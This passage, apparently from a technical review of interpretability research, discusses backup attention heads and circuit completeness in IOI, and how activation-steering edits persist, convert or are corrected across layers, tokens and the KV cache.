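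They then compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, on IOI and two other tasks. They measured completeness by how badly the model did with the circuit removed, which takes less computation than knocking out many subsets but isn't equivalent. A circuit with only one input of an AND gate can pass, because removing that input disables the gate. It would fail Wang and colleagues' test, because it can't operate the gate by itself.

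By this measure, the combined search found circuits that were more complete than those found by noising alone. Its circuits also varied less between random seeds. With ACDC on IOI, two noising circuits of 5,000 connections differed by an average of 127 more connections than two combined circuits did. With Edge Pruning, a method that learns which connections to keep, the gap was about 510 connections. The gate account predicts this reduction, since a noising search keeps an arbitrary input of each OR gate. For Edge Pruning, however, the combined method averages the results of two searches, which would reduce random variation even if the gate account were wrong.

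Faithfulness hardly changed, except with a gradient-based method that had missed all OR connections. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is therefore largely theoretical for now.

The gates found in IOI fit the heads' known functions. Inputs to an OR gate almost always come from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. Inputs to an AND gate usually come from heads with different functions.

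Real heads rarely behave like exact gates, though. The name mover L9H9 has a denoising effect of 2.575 and a noising effect of 0.294, so it would count as an ADDER input if the cutoff for both effects were 0.2, and as an OR input if it were 0.5. The two effects themselves show how much redundancy there is without depending on a cutoff.

OR connections also matter when researchers compare circuits for different tasks. Two tasks can share a connection without conflicting if one of them has another path that would work. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts circuits into logical formulas and counts how many conditions can't hold together. It uses this method to study fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, where counting shared components would have overstated the conflict between tasks.

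### Why a dormant backup is harder to find

Both heads in the toy OR gate are always active, but a backup head can change its output when the name movers fail. Even denoising may then underestimate the backup head's effect, because the inserted output comes from a run in which the name movers were working. In the measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, L10H2 contributes only about 0.12 to the metric when denoised, but ablating it after the name movers lowers the metric by 0.31.

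Gong and colleagues therefore start from a known part of the circuit, the primary set, and look for components whose ablation matters more once that set is gone. They justify this with a proof that measurements from the intact model can be insufficient. The proof constructs a model whose output along some direction is

$$q + (1-q)\,a_b$$

where $q$ is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it has been removed, and $a_b$ is the activation of a backup $b$. A second component, $n$, isn't connected to the output at all. Both have an activation of 1.

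While the primary set is present, the output is 1 whatever $b$ does, so ablating $b$ has no effect and the derivative of the output with respect to $a_b$ is $1-q = 0$. The same is true of $n$, so any score based on a component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model must rank $b$ and $n$ equally. When the primary set is removed, the output is still 1, but ablating $b$ lowers it to 0, while ablating $n$ still has no effect.

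This formula is an OR gate, so denoising could find $b$, but the proof doesn't cover denoising or measures that relate one head to another. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the sizes of their outputs tracked those of the name movers. This required no ablation and separated backups from other heads almost as well as their own method did, so the real backups are easier to find than the one in the proof.

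### Conditional co-ablation, step by step

Gong and colleagues call their method conditional co-ablation (CoAx). It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a set of prompts and record the logits.
2. Ablate each candidate head separately and measure how much the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each candidate again and measure the change from the logits in step 3.
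5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

To measure the size of a change $v$ in the logits, they use

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

averaged over prompts, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ in the clean run. This is the variance of the change, weighted by probability. If two names each have a probability of 0.5, raising one logit by 1 and lowering the other by 1 has a size of 1, while raising both by 1 has a size of 0. The measure doesn't require knowing the right answer.

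CoAx takes little compute. For the 141 heads of GPT-2 small outside the primary set, it requires 283 ablated runs over the prompts, compared with 567 to measure every pairwise interaction with the three name movers. A full scan took under six seconds on GPT-2 small and six minutes on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads.

### How well it finds the IOI backups

IOI is the best place to test the method because Wang and colleagues had already labelled eight backup heads. Ablating the name movers alone lowers the margin between the two names by only 0.28. Ablating the backups as well lowers it by 1.30, whereas the effects of ablating each of the eleven heads separately add up to 0.67.

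Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score 0.5.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method in the intact model (AtP* GradDrop) | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the gradient method's score after the removal | 0.938 |
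| Growth in the ablation effect (CoAx) | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since the gradient method does nearly as well when used both before and after the removal. The comparison also has to involve the right heads, since the matched sets of three other heads scored only 0.40 on average.

The ablation method matters less. CoAx scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with zero, mean, resample and random-noise replacements, although Ahmad and colleagues showed that experimenters don't control the dose an ablation delivers.

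Despite the high ROC-AUC, only four of the top eight heads were labelled backups, and only six of the top 20. Ablation in the intact model did far worse, placing none of the eight labelled backups in its top 20.

Squaring the changes may explain some of the misses. A head whose effect grows from 0.1 to 0.4 scores 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15, which ranks below a head whose effect grows only from 1 to 1.1 and scores 1.21 − 1 = 0.21. Dividing one size by the other instead of subtracting raised the ROC-AUC to 0.984 and put all eight backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues kept subtraction because dividing by a very small effect is unstable and because the difference relates directly to interaction terms.

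The labels are another concern, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, as CoAx does. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second set of five backups from attention patterns and direct effects in the intact model. CoAx scored 0.983 on this set, so its success doesn't depend on the original labeling method.

These backup heads switch on gradually, though the word "dormant" suggests a sudden change. When the researchers scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter, the average damage from ablating a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, as we would expect if compensation is a graded dependence.

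### Completing the circuit

Finding backups is useful for circuit claims only if adding them makes the circuit behave more like the model. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the name movers, one of the knockouts that completeness requires. They measured how much the margin dropped in the full model and in the circuit alone, and took the difference between the two drops as the incompleteness.

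They also ran a knockout test in the full model, removing the name movers together with eight selected heads. They measured how far the resulting margin was from the margin after removing the name movers and the labelled backups.

| Circuit | Incompleteness | Distance in the knockout test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without backups | 0.47 | – |
| With eight random heads | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| With the labelled backups | 0.30 | 0 |
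| With the top eight heads by CoAx | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| With the eight largest effects after the removal | 0.18 | 1.71 |

CoAx roughly halved the incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24. Choosing the heads with the largest effects after the removal lowered incompleteness further, even though those heads did worse than random ones in the knockout test. A circuit can therefore match the size of the model's response without containing the heads responsible for that response.

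The paper says that CoAx closely reproduces the knockout of the labelled backups. That seems generous, since a distance of 0.99 is large relative to the original margin of 2.57 and only slightly below the 1.24 for random heads. The full output probabilities matched better, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for random heads.

CoAx also ranks only heads whose effects grow after the name movers are removed. It is likely to give a low score to a negative name mover that opposes the right answer less after the removal, because that head's effect shrinks. Yet this reduced opposition is a large part of the compensation in IOI. The improvement also applies only to removing the name movers. A circuit completed for that removal could still behave differently from the model when other heads are removed, as the circuit of Wang and colleagues did in their hardest test.

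### Tests on other models

No other model has a documented set of backups, so for eight models from Pythia-160M to Llama 3.1 8B, Gong and colleagues used the four strongest induction heads as the primary set. They removed the primary set along with ten heads chosen by CoAx, tested how well the model continued a repeated sequence of random tokens, and compared the damage with that from removing ten random heads instead.

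The heads chosen by CoAx did more damage in all eight models, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B. In three of the eight, each model's next ten induction heads did more damage than the heads CoAx chose. Averaged over model families, CoAx scored 6.7 and the gradient method AtP* GradDrop scored 6.9, so comparing two states had no clear advantage here.

These tests also can't distinguish backups from heads that were important all along, because removing either kind would do a lot of damage. They show that CoAx finds important heads in newer models, but they are weaker evidence that it finds backups.

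CoAx's main practical limitation is that the analyst has to supply the primary set. The set can be incomplete, as CoAx scored 0.94 on IOI with just one of the name movers. Including wrong heads does more harm than leaving some out, since adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered the score to 0.74. Compensation can also hide the primary heads, so ordinary ablation isn't a safe way to choose them. Direct effects or denoising would be better starting points, as both rank L9H9 highly.

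### Does it matter if a few heads look less important?

Rushing and Nanda argue that compensation isn't too worrying for circuit claims, because these only require sorting components into important and unimportant. Importance is very unevenly spread, so even a large proportional error rarely moves a component from one group to the other. For example, if three components have effects of 5, 1 and 0.05, and compensation hides 70% of each, the measured effects are 1.5, 0.3 and 0.015. With a cutoff of 0.2, the first two count as important either way. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly argue that the remaining 30% of a large effect is usually still visible.

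The argument is reasonable for components whose effects are far above the cutoff and whose repair is partial. Rushing and Nanda note that repair is sometimes complete or more than complete, and that borderline components can end up in the wrong group if some are repaired more than others. Chen and colleagues' results give the argument some support, because OR connections contributed the least to the output and finding more of them barely improved faithfulness.

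The name movers in IOI write most of the answer, but ablation understates their effect. Although they contribute 2.52 to the margin directly, removing them lowers it by only 0.28, about 11% of that contribution. Gong and colleagues found randomly drawn sets of three heads that did as much damage when removed. Removing the S-inhibition heads, which only direct the name movers' attention, lowers the margin by 1.31. Ranking the two groups by ablation would therefore put the name movers far below the S-inhibition heads.

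The argument also doesn't help with backups, because it concerns important components that look somewhat less important than they are, whereas a backup has a small effect in the intact model. Lowering the cutoff far enough to include the backups would let in many irrelevant heads too. Missing the backups may be acceptable if the goal is to list the main components of the intact model. But if someone wants to disable a behaviour by removing its circuit, the backups could keep it going.

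### Comparing the remedies

The right remedy depends on the claim, because different remedies test different things. In the table, a run means one pass over the whole set of prompts.

| Method | What it measures | Cost | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freezing all later components | A component's direct effect | One clean run if the normalization scale is fixed | Leaves out everything the component does through later parts |
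| Freezing chosen heads after an ablation | The repair those heads carry out | One run for each set of heads | Requires candidates |
| Freezing normalization | The ablation's effect without rescaling | One extra clean run | Leaves other repair in place |
| Path patching | The effect along chosen connections | One run for each path | Can miss redundant paths |
| Noising and denoising | Redundancy and joint dependence | About twice the cost of one method | Can underestimate backups that change their output |
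| Joint ablation | The damage from losing a group | One run for each group | Too many possible groups to test them all |
| CoAx | Growth in a head's effect after a chosen loss | Two runs for each head | Requires a primary set |

Freezing normalization is easy to add to the other methods. When Gong and colleagues froze it during CoAx, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

Freezing chosen heads is the most direct test of whether their response maintains the behaviour, but a larger drop in the margin doesn't mean a better set of backups. After the name movers were removed, freezing the top eight heads from AtP* GradDrop lowered the margin by 1.36, while freezing the labelled backups lowered it by 0.57. None of the eight was a labelled backup, so other heads evidently respond too, and the size of the drop alone isn't enough to identify which heads have taken over the name movers' function.

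Path patching makes the analysis more detailed but does not solve the OR problem. ACDC works on single connections and still keeps only one input of an OR gate. The version of path patching that Wang and colleagues used let MLP layers respond while holding the other attention heads fixed. Their estimates of direct effects can therefore include repair by MLP neurons, which the stricter definition excludes.

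Intervening on a group of components together is the surest way to find out what the group does, provided we have some reason to choose that group. A run of neighbouring layers is an easy choice. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* reports that in GPT-2 XL, restoring several adjacent MLP layers together on factual prompts had a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Restoring the layers one at a time had suggested that they played only a weak role.

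## Does a steering edit survive the layers and tokens that follow it?

Whether a steering vector changes what a model writes depends on what later layers and tokens do with it.

A steering vector may persist in the residual stream, with its effect lasting only as long as it stays there. Later layers may convert the vector into new outputs that carry the effect even without the original vector. They may also correct for the vector by adding outputs that oppose it, until little of the change is left.

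A researcher can tell these outcomes apart by adding a vector and subtracting it again several layers later. Suppose the output is the sum of the stream's values along two directions, $d$ and $w$, and the researcher adds 1 along $d$.

| What the layers in between write | Change in the output | Change after subtracting the 1 again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (persistence) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 along $w$ (conversion) | 2 | 1 |
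| −1 along $d$ (correction) | 0 | −1 |

Attention heads can both pass on a steering vector's effect and partly cancel it. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traces a refusal vector through the attention heads, whose value and output matrices turn it into new vectors. For two of the three methods of making the refusal vector, one head (L25H6) wrote a vector that raises the logits of words about harm. Another head (L17H6) lowered the logits of those words, removing part of what the steering had added.

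### An edit that later steps use

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve edited a value that the model needed for its next step. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a list of moves and write the current state after each one. Each state has two visible bits, which don't depend on the order of the moves, and one hidden bit, which does. The task has two versions, Q8 and D8, with different rules for the hidden bit.

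The edit changed the residual stream at layer 12, at the token that gives the current hidden bit, to resemble the stream for the opposite bit. It added the difference between the average activations for the two bit values, restricted to 16 directions, and left the printed token unchanged. If later layers use the edited value, the model should apply the next move to the edited state.

The edit succeeded on 80% of the test items in Q8 and 91% in D8, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same dimension. Changing the upcoming move changed the predicted state to match. The researchers also inserted an activation from a run whose next state conflicted with the current move. In Q8, the model followed the current move 80% of the time and the other run's next state 20%. The model therefore used the edited value to compute the next state rather than copying a finished answer from it.

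The result depended on how the model was trained. The original model and a version trained only on final answers stayed at chance, although a probe could read the hidden bit perfectly at the edited token in both. A probe can therefore read a value that later layers don't use.

One edit was enough here because later layers had learned to read from the edited location. In Q8, a single attention connection at layer 22 carried about 94% of the effect. In D8, it took ablating four connections to remove 69% of the effect, and ablating them together removed more than the sum of their separate effects. Ablating the layer 23 connection alone lowered the score by only 0.069, but ablating it after the other three lowered the score by a further 0.258.

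Shih and colleagues also let the model write its own list of states. In D8, the model followed the edited branch about 86% of the time at each of the next three states. But the states it wrote from that branch became part of the text, so the later ones may have followed from the text instead of the edited activation.

### A natural activation that does almost nothing alone

Most steering has no such known value to edit, so Shih and colleagues asked whether an ordinary steering vector at least recreates the activation the model would naturally have when doing a task. They used function vectors, which average the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrate the task.

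Each test prompt gave ten examples of a task with the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer showed what to do. Qwen2.5-7B had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English into Spanish. The researchers edited the last token of the prompt after block 7 in Qwen or block 8 in Llama. They measured how much each edit favoured the right answer over an alternative, as a share of the gain from a reference edit. The reference edit patched in the activation from a correct prompt after every remaining block.

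| Edit at the last prompt token | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural activation after every remaining block | 1 | 1 |
| Natural activation after one block | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Vector for another task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

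Patching the natural activation once gave less than 2% of the reference gain. The effective function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. So successful steering at these sites doesn't work by restoring the model's natural activation.

The last of the repeated patches fixes the final residual vector at the patched token, so the logits for the first answer token must match those from the correct prompt, whatever the earlier patches did. The reference therefore measures how much there was to gain, not how well repeated edits combine. The top two rows aren't evidence that many patches add up to something that one patch can't do.

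The failure of the single patch is also less surprising given where the function vectors come from. The heads that supply them are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, after the edited blocks, so the natural activation at block 7 or 8 can't contain their output. When those heads run, they attend to earlier tokens that still hold the shuffled examples. A patch at a later block might have had a much larger effect, and Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the model could build the task state later or spread it over several activations.

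They also steered the Q8 model with a vector made from head outputs, which produced the intended next state on 64% of held-out examples. At most 13.4% of this vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions of the earlier edit, and they conclude that the vector doesn't write directly to the same stored value. That may be too strong, because the vector was 2.19 times as long as the earlier edit and had a median cosine similarity of 0.254 with it. Its component along that edit was therefore roughly 0.56 times the edit's length, which might be enough to flip a stored bit. Steering again without that component would test this.

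### Taking the vector out again

Shih and colleagues tested whether later layers convert a function vector into something that lasts. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, which left in place everything the layers in between had written in response. They did this for seven vectors in each model.

In all 14 cases, early subtraction eliminated the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when subtraction was delayed until blocks 22 to 24 of Qwen's 28, or blocks 18 to 25 of Llama's 32. In the earlier table's terms, the vectors mostly persisted, and early layers didn't quickly convert them into an independent task state.

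Even the late survival may not reflect a task state, because comparison vectors for other purposes also began to affect the answer, at blocks 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama. The researchers describe these depths as similar to the task effect's, but they differ by at least seven blocks.

Later layers have to process the persisting vector; it doesn't act on the logits directly. In a supplementary test, adding it only after the last block had an effect of −0.032 in Qwen and 0.057 in Llama. Apparently the vector also has to remain in the later layers' input for a large part of the model. A single addition to the residual stream reaches every block that follows, so it resembles a long series of edits, and subtracting the vector early removes it from the input of the remaining blocks.

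The vector also does not seem to represent "give the correct answer". When the researchers assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels, the unsteered models mostly followed the new assignment, but the vector's effect did not switch with it.

### Shifts that don't turn into later vectors

Steering vectors trained separately at many layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved its maths by similar amounts. Sinii and colleagues tested whether this is because later layers turn an early vector into the one trained there. They compared the shift that an early vector causes at a later layer with the vector trained for that layer. The similarity fell quickly over the following layers, until the two were nearly orthogonal. The same happened in Llama-3.1-8B.

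Two orthogonal vectors can have the same effect on behaviour, so the researchers trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be orthogonal to the original ones. Neither performed as well as the originals. They conclude that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms.

When a steering vector is added at an early layer, its effect varies from token to token by layer 15. A vector trained for layer 15 is the same at every token, so it would have to achieve the improvement differently, even though both vectors produce similar average shifts in the final residual stream.

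Conversion is easiest to see near the end of a model. In Qwen, the vector for the second-to-last layer has only one more block to pass through. Adding it after that block's attention step kept more than half of the gain, so most of the effect comes through the MLP. Adding it only to the values of one attention head recovered the full gain. That head writes the same converted vector into the residual stream whatever it attends to.

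### Early edits that later layers correct

Some of the clearest evidence of correction comes from diffusion language models. These models start with a response made entirely of mask tokens and replace the masks over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) found that two such models, LLaDA and Dream, represent how much of the response they have already filled in. The models aren't given this number, but probes could recover it from single activations.

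The researchers edited LLaDA's activations by subtracting the average for the current stage from every token and adding the average for another stage. Late in the network, at layer 29 of 32, an edit towards a later stage made the model more confident in its predictions, and an edit towards an earlier stage made it less confident, as expected. In early layers, the same edits had little more effect than a random change of equal size.

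Rulli and colleagues then edited layer 6 and used the probes to follow the result. The readings for the edited and clean runs differed at first, but in most cases they were nearly the same by the final blocks. When the edit pushed towards a completely filled-in response, some of the difference remained at the end. The change could reach layer 31 at early steps, when most of the response was still masked, but it disappeared within a few layers at later steps.

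The edit doesn't change which positions hold masks, so later layers can probably recompute the right stage from the tokens. That makes this signal unusually easy to correct. But a steering vector for an angry tone may not contradict anything in the prompt, in which case later layers would have no correct value to restore.

Probes can also exaggerate a correction. These probes were trained on clean activations, so they could miss a change that later layers had converted into a form they had not been trained on. The researchers also averaged the readings over tokens before comparing the runs, which lets opposite errors cancel. But the weak effect of early edits on the output supports their interpretation. They suggest that opposing contributions from attention and MLP blocks may produce the correction. Adjacent layers in several ordinary language models also partly cancel each other.

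An early edit can fail even if nothing corrects it. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied short factual and reasoning prompts in Gemma-2-2B. At layer 15 of 26, a small trained network could recover the answer from the residual stream with over 70% accuracy, but the model's own unembedding gave the right answer on none of the prompts. Steering from one answer to another had no effect at that layer. Steering worked in late layers, where the answer could be recovered with the unembedding. For example, an edit at layer 22 redirected prompts about London to "Paris", while one at the middle layer did nothing.

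Across 24 pairs of concepts, the unembedding's best accuracy at any layer predicted the strongest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Billa explains this by treating the added vector as if it went straight to the logits. That explanation fits late edits to single-word answers but not the function vectors, which worked from block 7 or 8 and did almost nothing after the last block. To explain why an early edit failed, a researcher therefore has to follow the change through the layers in between as well as compare layers.

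### Why do effective vectors have to be so large?

Correction probably isn't the main reason for the function vectors' extra length, though it may contribute, since a vector that later layers oppose has to start out larger. For correction to explain the extra length, later layers would have to cancel about 99% of the vector in Qwen and 96% in Llama, assuming the natural size would otherwise have been enough. Subtracting the vector afterwards should then leave a large push in the opposite direction, but Shih and colleagues report that the task-specific effect disappeared, not that it reversed.

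Their measurements also don't suggest a threshold that only large vectors can cross. In Qwen, the vector at natural size had an effect of 0.007. Multiplying the unrounded value by 77 gives 0.56, close to the 0.544 measured at full strength. In Llama, the same calculation gives 0.43, about half the measured 0.824. The small effects are too uncertain to show a precise relation, but the Qwen result is what we would expect if each unit of the vector has very little effect.

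A simpler explanation is that a single vector has to replace the task information that heads in several layers bring to the last token on a correct prompt. Because the vector is added before those heads run, it also has to outweigh what they read from the shuffled examples. It would therefore have to be large even if no layer responded by writing in the opposite direction.

Some of the effect may also come from the vector's length. In Qwen, a vector for another task worked slightly better than the right one at the same length, though a random vector had a much weaker effect. In Llama, only the right vector worked. Adding a large vector also makes normalization shrink the rest of the residual stream, which could weaken competing information.

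The length a steering vector needs also depends on how many tokens are edited, because an edit to only one token has to produce the whole effect.

### How the cache carries an edit forward

In the prefill phase, a model processes the whole prompt and stores the keys and values that its attention heads compute for each token in the KV cache (*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, 2026). For each new token, it computes a query, key and value, adds the key and value to the cache, and attends to the cached entries of all earlier tokens.

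Suppose a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream after layer 16 at one token. From layer 17 on, that token's keys and values are computed from the altered stream. The model stores them, so every later token can attend to them. They stay the same as the text grows, but they share attention with more tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the edited token 1% of its weight in a 100-token context and 0.1% in a 1,000-token context.

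The cache can therefore carry the edit directly to layers 17 and above at the next token. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* found little carry-over, but it measured the next token only at layer 16, so it would have missed any carry-over in layers 17 to 31. In a second version of the experiment, feeding in the token chosen by the steered model also changed little, so the text had only a small immediate effect.

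The cache doesn't carry an edit forward if later heads no longer attend to the edited position. In the image-and-text models studied in *Line of Sight*, heads stopped attending to the image tokens at about layer 12, and zeroing those tokens after that layer had almost no effect on the coherence of the text.

Steering can also edit the cache itself. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the stored keys and values at one token after the model has processed the prompt. The higher layers have already run at that token, so only computation at later tokens can respond to the edit or correct it. The paper presents this as a more stable alternative to adding a vector at every step, where each edit acts on a stream that already reflects the previous ones.

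*Knowledge Packs* (2026) edits only the stored values. Many models encode a token's position by rotating its key, and in that study arithmetic on the rotated keys destroyed them. The earlier method also changes keys, so the problem probably depends on how a researcher computes the edit.

### One token, the prompt or every token

A single edited token can in principle do the work of an extra word in the prompt. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove this for one attention head. Let the last token of the prompt have an unnormalized attention weight $a_t$ and a value $v_t$, and let an added word have $a_p$ and $v_p$. The head's output is the same as with the added word if the edit gives the existing token

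$$a' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

For example, if the existing token has a weight of 2 and a value of 1, and the added word has a weight of 3 and a value of 6, the edited token needs a weight of 5 and a value of 4 to match their combined effect. One added vector can produce both the new weight and the new value if some direction in the residual stream changes the token's attention score without changing its value.

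The edit matches the prompt exactly for one query at one layer. Queries from other tokens would divide attention between the two original tokens differently. Zhu and Zhu show that the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from the queries that match, and that longer prompts are generally harder to imitate. They don't claim that one edit reproduces a prompt throughout a model.

Their behavioural tests are more directly useful. They began steering at the last token of the prompt and stopped after a short span, sometimes just that one token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control from steering every token, and it did less damage to the models' other abilities. It even affected the format of final answers that came after long reasoning.

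The effect could have lasted that long in two ways. Later tokens could attend to the edited cache entries, or the edit could change the first few words, which then influence the rest. Zhu and Zhu allow for both. Giving the same opening words to an unsteered model would help separate the two, because that model would have the same text without the edited cache.

Edits at well-chosen points during generation can also be enough. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steered the reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B away from rechecking its work by adding a vector with the same norm as the residual stream, only at paragraph breaks. On the GSM8K maths test, this cut the number of generated tokens by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Even a few edits can have substantial side effects, though. On hard competition problems, steering at the same strength made the model switch into Chinese in 37% of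 its responses.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists the largest steering strength used for each choice of tokens in a Gemma and a Llama model. The table's middle column shows how the edit reaches a newly generated token.

| Edited tokens | What reaches a new token | Largest strength (Gemma, Llama) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All prompt tokens | Altered entries for the whole prompt | 5, 5 |
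| Last prompt token | Altered entries for one token | 50, 80 |
| All generated tokens | The vector itself and altered entries for earlier generated tokens | 50, 80 |
| All tokens | The vector itself and altered entries for the whole text | 3, 3 |

The researchers used 10 to 16 times as much strength when editing one prompt token as when editing all of them, though these are settings they chose, not measured limits. The number of edited tokens can't be the only factor, because they used the same high strength on generated tokens, and a response has many of those. Editing the whole prompt may be more disruptive because it alters the model's only record of what the user asked.

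### Restarting while the steering continues

Sometimes a model goes off topic under steering and then returns to the question while the steering continues. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied this in five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They asked the models 38 practical questions, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered each answer towards an unrelated feature from a sparse autoencoder.

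The researchers added a feature's direction at every generated token, at layer 33 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Another language model split each response into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt. For each feature, the researchers chose a steering strength at which the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

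In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked about probability while being steered with a feature for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then explained probability. The score rose from 0 to 75, though the new attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, a rule from optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and improved in 3.8%. The improvement rate was below 1% in each of the four smaller models. The models also differ in design and training, so size may not explain the difference. Restarts were most common at strengths slightly below the usual setting. Stronger steering tended to produce repetitive text that the model didn't recover from.

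Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. Vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave an improvement rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on autoencoder features. Asking the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%.

### What triggers a restart, and what sustains it

A steered model that corrects itself could be detecting the added vector or responding to its own off-topic text. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave the openings of off-topic responses to the same model without steering. It tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered model's attempts succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. The off-topic text alone is therefore enough to trigger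 an attempt, and steering appears to make attempts rarer and less successful.

Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain, because the vector is still pushing the other way. For 447 successful recoveries, the researchers compared three kinds of steered text, using a separate relevance score:

- Text with no on-topic opening scored 8.7.
- Text that continued an on-topic opening, as long as the recovered passage, scored 30.4.
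- The model's own text after its correction scored 54.5.

On-topic text in the context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own corrective words may be a stronger cue than an ordinary on-topic opening, that self-correction may activate other internal mechanisms, or that the model may use the added vector as information about what to suppress.

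Selection could also account for some of the remainder. These 447 episodes are in the comparison because the model's last attempt scored higher than its first. The continuations of the ready-made openings weren't selected for success in this way, so the comparison favours the model's own text.

The researchers also looked for features that contribute to restarts. They found 26 that responded differently depending on whether an answer was matched with the right question. Setting all 26 to zero lowered the improvement rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing similar random features did not lower it.

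On 20 new questions, removing the 18 features that are more active on off-topic text lowered the rate of successful recoveries from 5.0% to 3.3%. Removing the other eight instead lowered it to 2.9%, and removing all 26 lowered it to 3.8%. If the two separate reductions added up, removing all 26 would have lowered it to about 1%. But each condition had about 240 responses and only 7 to 12 successful recoveries, which is too few to establish an interaction between the groups, or even that both groups matter.

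### How restarting differs from self-repair

In self-repair, later layers respond to an edit within one forward pass, before the model writes another token. A restart takes many passes. The steered model first writes off-topic text, so any correction by its later layers was not enough to keep it on topic. That text then becomes input and influences what the model writes next. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the hydra effect does not require the model to process its own output.

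To study self-repair, a researcher therefore keeps the tokens fixed and measures or freezes later components, whereas studying recovery in the text requires moving the text into a run without the edit, as in the test with off-topic openings. A restart doesn't show that any layer has cancelled the vector, and the leftover reference to Snell's law suggests that the vector still had an effect.

The restart rate also can't show how much self-repair occurred. Suppose one model's later layers cancel half of an added vector and another model's cancel none of it. If researchers chose each model's strength by the score of its first attempt, they would give the first model a vector about twice as long, and both models would then go off topic to the same degree. The difference would appear in the strengths the researchers chose or in measurements of the vector at later layers.

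## Does steering at several layers work better than steering at one?

Adding vectors at several layers often changes a model's behaviour more than adding one vector at a single layer, but the vectors' total strength is usually greater too. None of the studies below directly compares the two at equal total strength, so it's hard to tell how much of the extra effect comes from using more layers.

The simplest method is to measure the difference between two average activations at every layer of the unedited model and add all the differences. This can also count the same shift more than once, as in the made-up model where two additions doubled the intended change.

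### Measuring each vector with the earlier ones in place

Sequential estimation avoids this by measuring each vector on a model that already has the earlier edits. Nguyen and colleagues build on a version called Mean Activation Transport (Mean-AcT), which uses examples of the unwanted behaviour as source prompts and examples of the wanted behaviour as target prompts.

1. Run both sets up to the first layer to be edited, and subtract the source average from the target average.
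2. Add this vector on the source prompts only, then run both sets through the next layer.
3. Use the difference that remains there as the next layer's vector.
4. Repeat up to the last edited layer.

Leaving the target prompts unedited matters because a vector added to both sets would mostly cancel out of the next difference, and the researchers would measure nearly the same gap as before.

### A feedback controller across layers

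Nguyen and colleagues treat the remaining gap as the error in a control problem, with layers in place of time steps. If $g_l$ is the gap at layer $l$, their controller adds the vector

$$v_l = K_p\, g_l + K_i\,(g_0 + g_1 + \cdots + g_{l-1}) + K_d\,(g_l - g_{l-1})$$

The proportional term ($K_p$) corrects a fixed share of the current gap, the integral term ($K_i$) keeps adding correction while a small gap persists, and the derivative term ($K_d$) weakens the correction when the gap is closing quickly.

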